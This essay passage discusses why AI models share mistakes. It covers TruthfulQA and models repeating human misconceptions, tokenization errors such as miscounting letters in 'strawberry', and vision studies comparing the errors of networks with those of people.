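To find inherited mistakes, researchers need to know which mistakes people make. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2022) built *TruthfulQA* from 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, while people were truthful on 94%. Larger models were generally less truthful, as we would expect if models that predict human writing better also reproduce its misconceptions better.

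That result applies to early models, and developers have since trained chatbots to avoid many such errors. The group chose some questions because an earlier model had failed on them, so the scores overstate how often models repeat misconceptions in ordinary use. But the test shows that language models can inherit specific false beliefs from people.

Whether such an answer is a mistake for the model depends on its task. Landau and Keren discuss the theory that a state's content depends on its function, which a system can acquire by learning from success and failure. Training on text alone rewards a model for predicting what people write, so repeating a popular myth may count as success. Training that rewards true answers changes what counts as success and may give the same internal state a different function.

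Other mistakes that models share come from the training recipe. Many language models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they process text in chunks that usually contain several letters. People who can spell the word rarely make this mistake, so models could hardly have inherited it from human writing. Such errors are evidence that not all agreement between models comes from world structure or human bias.

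*Beyond Accuracy* (Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann, 2020) found that different convolutional networks made mistakes on many of the same pictures, but that the overlap between their mistakes and people's was little above chance. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained without labels made mistakes similar to those of models trained with labels, while people still made different ones. The models' shared mistakes probably came from common features of the models or their training pictures, not from human perception.

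Models trained on much larger collections of pictures often made more human-like errors. People had selected those collections, so the models may have inherited more human bias. Or they may have become better at seeing, so that they now failed mainly on pictures that are hard for any observer. To tell which, researchers would need equally difficult pictures of two kinds: some that people misjudge because of how human vision works, such as visual illusions, and others that lack information, such as pictures with blurred outlines. If models with different designs repeated people's errors more often on the first kind, inherited bias would be the better explanation.
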